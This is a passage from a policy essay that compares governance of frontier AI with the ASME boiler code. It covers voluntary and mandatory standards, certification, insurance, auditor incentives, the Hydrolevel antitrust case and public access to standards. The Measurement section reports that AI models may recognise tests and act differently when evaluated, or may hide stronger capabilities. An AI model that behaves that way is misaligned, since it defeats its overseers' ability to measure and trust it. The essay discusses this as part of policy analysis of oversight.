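Because the accord is voluntary, a company does not break the law merely by backing out. But Mueller and Yoo point out that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could pursue companies that falsely claim to follow a standard. And if the January standards came out as federal guidance, California, New York or Illinois could recognize any part that matched its own requirements, which would give that part legal force for developers that chose to follow it.

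### Should the standards be binding?

The main proposals all use technical expertise from industry and give government some role. They differ on whether companies must take part and who decides whether they have done enough.

Mueller and Yoo want voluntary standards that companies, researchers and civil-society groups write together. They call this a "second-best" solution and compare it with regulation as it works in practice. Regulators learn about new technology late and respond slowly. For example, European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act for systems with a single purpose, and had to rework it when ChatGPT appeared. Standards bodies include people who build the systems. Companies can also decline to use a bad standard, whereas a bad regulation binds everyone until somebody changes it.

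The internet is the best historical example for people who think AI standards should be tested before they become law. In the 1980s many governments backed a set of network standards called OSI, which its designers had planned in detail before anyone knew what would work. OSI lost to the internet protocols, whose engineers wanted to see a working version before they approved anything.

But companies may not adopt a standard that costs money and brings no quick return. Mueller and Yoo concede that this may be true of standards against bias. They expect lawsuits, damage to reputation and the threat of regulation to hold companies to such standards. The threat of regulation is a weak point in their case, because they also cite the federal government's hostility to regulators as a reason to prefer a system that needs few of them. That hostility makes the threat less credible.

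Companies might also dominate the writing of standards. Under common rules, a standards body with only 15 per cent civil-society participants could declare a consensus even if most of them objected. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group instead. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, see a similar problem in testing, where the companies that make AI also help design and market the evaluations.

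In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes giving companies a stronger reason to seek certification. Government would license several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) when customers misuse their models, but would remain liable under civil-rights and consumer-protection laws.

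Ball's best argument is that nobody yet knows how to govern frontier AI, so several certifiers should try different methods and compete. The certifiers would examine the whole company rather than a single model, since developers update models almost weekly and a threshold based on today's models soon goes out of date. A certifier could also pass safety information between rival companies that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. This is a real advantage, because *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal limit on self-regulation.

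Certifiers might compete by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes government oversight and other safeguards against this. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* accepts private governance for most technologies but argues that AI is different. Companies can also choose not to be certified. Ball's incentive works on developers that fear lawsuits, and a reckless start-up with few assets might not fear them. Voluntary boiler inspection in Britain had the same weakness.

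Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, rejects both approaches. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for mandatory standards that developers do not set alone, with government having the final say. Developers would have to pass tests before release, and complying with the rules would not protect them from lawsuits.

ARI mainly objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That is a fair criticism of SB 53, which requires a company to follow its safety framework but lets it choose what the framework contains. It is less fair to the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it.

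ARI also argues that binding rules with a fixed procedure would limit officials as well as developers, which should appeal to companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI regards this as de facto licensing.

The main reply is that government knows too little to write good rules and moves too slowly to keep them up to date. Mueller and Yoo note that private companies have paid new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. Lindsey cites as a warning a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament intended the rule for steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but it also covered the light motor cars that came later, and it lasted until 1896.

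ARI would let developers' expertise inform the rules and eventually let government-approved private assessors do the checking. But it concedes that no independent market for such assessments exists yet, so government would have to do the first checks itself. Mueller and Yoo think government is badly equipped to do this.

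## Where does the comparison with boilers hold, and where does it fail?

The ASME code is a useful precedent only if it made boilers safer. It very probably did, but nobody can say by how much.

### Did the code work?

The best early American figures come from Hartford's records. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in March 1881, used them to report 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Forty-seven of the explosions were in woodworking mills. If the rate Fressoz gives for 1882–92 (20 explosions per 10,000 boilers) already held in 1880, the country had about 85,000 boilers.

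The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) counts 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996, long after adoption. An "incident" can be any failure of equipment, materials or people, with or without an explosion, so the apparent twelvefold increase since 1880 doesn't show that explosions became more common.

Injuries are easier to compare. About 77 people were injured in 1996, based on the National Board's figure of one injury for every 27 incidents, compared with 555 in 1880. The 1996 figure also includes Canada and pressure vessels, and there was far more equipment by then. According to Brennan, manufacturers eventually registered 1.8 million items with the National Board each year. Both counts surely missed some accidents, but the risk from any one boiler must have fallen enormously.

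It is much harder to show that the code was the reason. The two counts are more than a century apart. A proper test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early and states that waited, but nobody seems to have published one. The states that waited, such as South Carolina, are also the least likely to have counted their explosions.

Several other things changed in the meantime. Steelmakers produced more reliable plate, and welded seams replaced riveted ones. Factories stopped making their own steam power. The economic historian Warren Devine estimated that steam drove about four-fifths of American factory machinery in 1900 and electric motors drove 78 per cent of it by 1929. Much of the electricity came from power stations with fewer, larger boilers and trained staff. Inspection also worked without ASME's help. Congress put locomotive boilers under federal inspection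 in 1911, and deaths from them fell steeply before ASME had any rules for locomotives.

These causes overlap with the code, which specified the steel, later set the rules for welding, and required an inspector's approval, so the data can't separate their effects from the code's. The most specific claim the evidence supports is that large new boilers built to the code could not fail as the Grover boiler did, because they had no lap seams. By the 1990s the leading causes of incidents were low water, operator error and poor maintenance. That fits with construction defects having become rare, but careless operation had always been a common cause.

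### Measurement

An engineer could calculate a boiler's bursting pressure before it was used. Recent reviews by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, show that AI evaluators have no equivalent method.

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its own systems. It rated the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also made "low" their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the training or safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently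 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Rating the risk "low" on these grounds is a bit like passing a boiler because its pressure is low, without knowing how strong its plates are.

The closest thing AI has to a factor of safety is a warning threshold set below the level of real danger. Anthropic has one for models that automate research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Two engineers reading the same pressure gauge would agree on whether a boiler had passed its limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible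 interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

Some of the tools for measuring AI are also poor. Models scored so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests could not measure how much further their abilities went. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey for its February report. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

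A steel plate also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

Boilers were not always well understood. Nancy Leveson's 1992 essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* describes the decades when engineers built high-pressure engines faster than anyone could explain why they burst. Safety devices did less good than their inventors hoped, partly because the inventors were guessing at the causes. Leveson thought software was in a similar position. On that view, AI today should be compared with the steam engines of the 1820s rather than the boilers of 1914, because the code was written after most of the science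 was done.

The formula also left things out, and the factor of safety of five was a rough allowance for them that was sometimes too small. American Machinist described a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual 90 pounds, killing the fireman and a Hartford inspector, Patrick Shields. The calculation also could not detect hidden lap-seam cracks. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of antique machinery, only X-rays or a notch cut in the seam will reliably find them.

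ASME restricted lap seams without waiting for a better test, which is the best argument that AI rules need not wait for exact measurement. But engineers could identify the lap seam as the faulty joint. There is no comparable agreement about which ways of training a model produce hidden faults, so the comparison is weak on measurement.

### Accidents and insurance

Boiler explosions were frequent and local. ASME says nearly all of them got little or no national attention, which hindered legislation but didn't stop insurers from learning from them. Around the start of 1890, The Locomotive printed a table that sorted 8,746 defects by type, from broken braces to overloaded safety valves, and marked 681 as dangerous. The magazine also numbered the year's explosions and described each one.

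Suppose an insurer covered 10,000 boilers, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of exploding in a given year. It should expect 20 explosions. If they are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 4.5

so the insurer would see between 11 and 29 explosions in almost every year and could set its prices accordingly. Now suppose that 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 0.2 per cent chance of a fault that harms them all. The average is still 20 claims a year. But the insurer would typically go centuries without a claim and then get 10,000 at once. The quiet years would teach it almost nothing about the price to charge.

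CSIS thinks insurers are already reacting to this problem. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April. CSIS applies nine criteria that the industry has long used to judge whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI fails three outright, because nobody can estimate the largest possible loss or how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see how customers use AI or whether promised safeguards exist. In CSIS's assessment, one faulty model could cause thousands of losses among unrelated customers, which makes AI more like terrorism or a pandemic than an ordinary liability risk.

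Some insurers still cover AI. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and covers its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern AI before covering them, much as Hartford inspected the boilers it insured. But specialist policies stop at about $25–50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds in a single settlement.

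Records of AI accidents may well improve. American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, so small harms at least are becoming common enough to count. CSIS wants NIST to run a database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy of a hosted model within days, whereas thousands of lap-seam boilers stayed in service for decades after engineers knew about the danger.

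Still, an insurer could not learn much about the chance of a catastrophe from a long list of copyright claims and bad medical answers. Insurers could probably help regulate everyday uses of AI as they did boilers. For the most severe risks, CSIS itself proposes that the federal government back private insurers, as it does for nuclear accidents.

### Who inspects, and who pays?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest plan for an AI equivalent of the authorized inspector. It calls for outside auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, such as training records, models' inner workings and staff interviews. Auditors would examine the whole company, including unreleased models it uses internally, because these can do harm too.

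The plan has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. Auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would rely less on the company. At the top level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

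A boiler certificate was good for a year because boilers change slowly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when the facts behind it change, and combining occasional deep reviews with constant automated monitoring.

The harder problem is the auditor's financial incentives. Factory owners paid for boiler inspections, but they paid an insurer that would lose money if the boiler burst. An AI auditor hired by a developer loses little if the model later causes harm, and may lose a client by being strict. The White House accord has this weakness because companies hire their own auditors.

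Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They say other ways of paying auditors should be "urgently explored", but they don't settle on one in their main recommendations. They do suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund checks on the quality of audits. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the authors work for organizations that would do this auditing or sell insurance based on it, so they have an interest in the proposal, as Meier had in a uniform boiler code.

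METR's experience shows that outside review depends heavily on the terms of access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, though it made no redactions. METR saw much more for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps.

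*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. This seems a little harsh, since METR has publicly called a developer's evidence inadequate, but Gyges is right that Anthropic could withdraw its authority. When California's boiler inspectors refused a certificate, the owner had no legal right to run the boiler, and an AI auditor needs a law to give its refusals the same effect.

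### The letter that ruined a competitor

Independent inspectors are of little use if one company controls what the rules mean. ASME learned this from a dispute over low-water fuel cutoffs, which shut off a boiler's burner when the water is too low.

McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades when a small rival, Hydrolevel, introduced a cutoff with a time delay. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee on heating boilers. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a delay. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. The reply, on ASME stationery, suggested that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used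 it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

Hardin was an executive at Hartford, the boiler insurer.

Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. McDonnell & Miller's successor and Hartford settled, but ASME fought the case to the Supreme Court and lost in 1982. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, the court held that a standards body is liable when people who appear to speak for it use that position to restrain competition. ASME was liable even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Justice Blackmun reasoned that ASME's reputation gave the letter its force and that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. Justice Powell, dissenting, feared that triple damages would cripple non-profit bodies that depend on volunteers. Congress partly agreed, and in 2004 it let standards bodies avoid triple damages if they give notice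 of their work.

The trouble came from a private interpretation of a reasonable rule. AI standards will leave more room for such interpretations, since "industry best practices" is far vaguer than anything in the boiler code. AI also has fewer leading companies, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology. In favour of the boiler model, the code survived the scandal, and ASME now publishes its interpretations. But the ruling came eleven years after the letter, too late to save Hydrolevel's business.

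### Which edition is the law?

If a law automatically follows each new edition of a private standard, the committee that writes the standard can change people's legal duties without a vote by elected officials. American courts have often refused to allow this. In 1919 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, because the legislature had handed its power to the private body that wrote the code. Federal agencies may incorporate only the particular edition of a standard that they have approved.

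A fixed edition avoids that objection but goes out of date. OSHA's rule on flammable liquids was still citing the 1968 edition of ASME's pressure-vessel rules half a century later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stays more current by reviewing new editions of the ASME code and adopting them through its normal rule-making, sometimes with extra conditions. This requires staff who can judge the engineering.

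Another solution is to make following the latest edition sufficient but not compulsory, as South Carolina did for boilers. Texas similarly ties a legal defence for AI to the most recent version of a federal framework. A company that dislikes a new version can defend itself in another way, so the delegation is easier to justify. Under the EU's AI Act, a harmonised standard gives companies a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has published a reference to it, so a public body has to accept each standard.

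Delays in updating standards matter more for AI than for boilers. An old boiler rule was usually still safe to follow, because steel of a given strength and thickness holds the same pressure in any year. But a test written for last year's AI models may measure nothing useful about this year's.

### Who may read it?

Standards bodies own the copyright in their standards and sell copies to fund the work of writing them. Once a standard becomes law, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* that a man could post local building codes online, because enacted law belongs to the public. In 2023 another appeals court ruled that the non-profit Public.Resource.Org made fair use of standards when it posted ones that government had incorporated by reference. The court did not decide whether those standards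 had lost their copyright.

The standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for the drafting. They have backed the Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress that would let them keep their copyright in standards adopted into law if they put those standards online for anyone to read for free. The bill narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed in the House in July 2024.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them can override commercial objections to releasing them. The case was about toy safety, but the reasoning should also apply to standards under the AI Act. If standards bodies lose sales as a result, they will need other funding. AI companies could easily provide it, which would give them even more influence over what the standards say.
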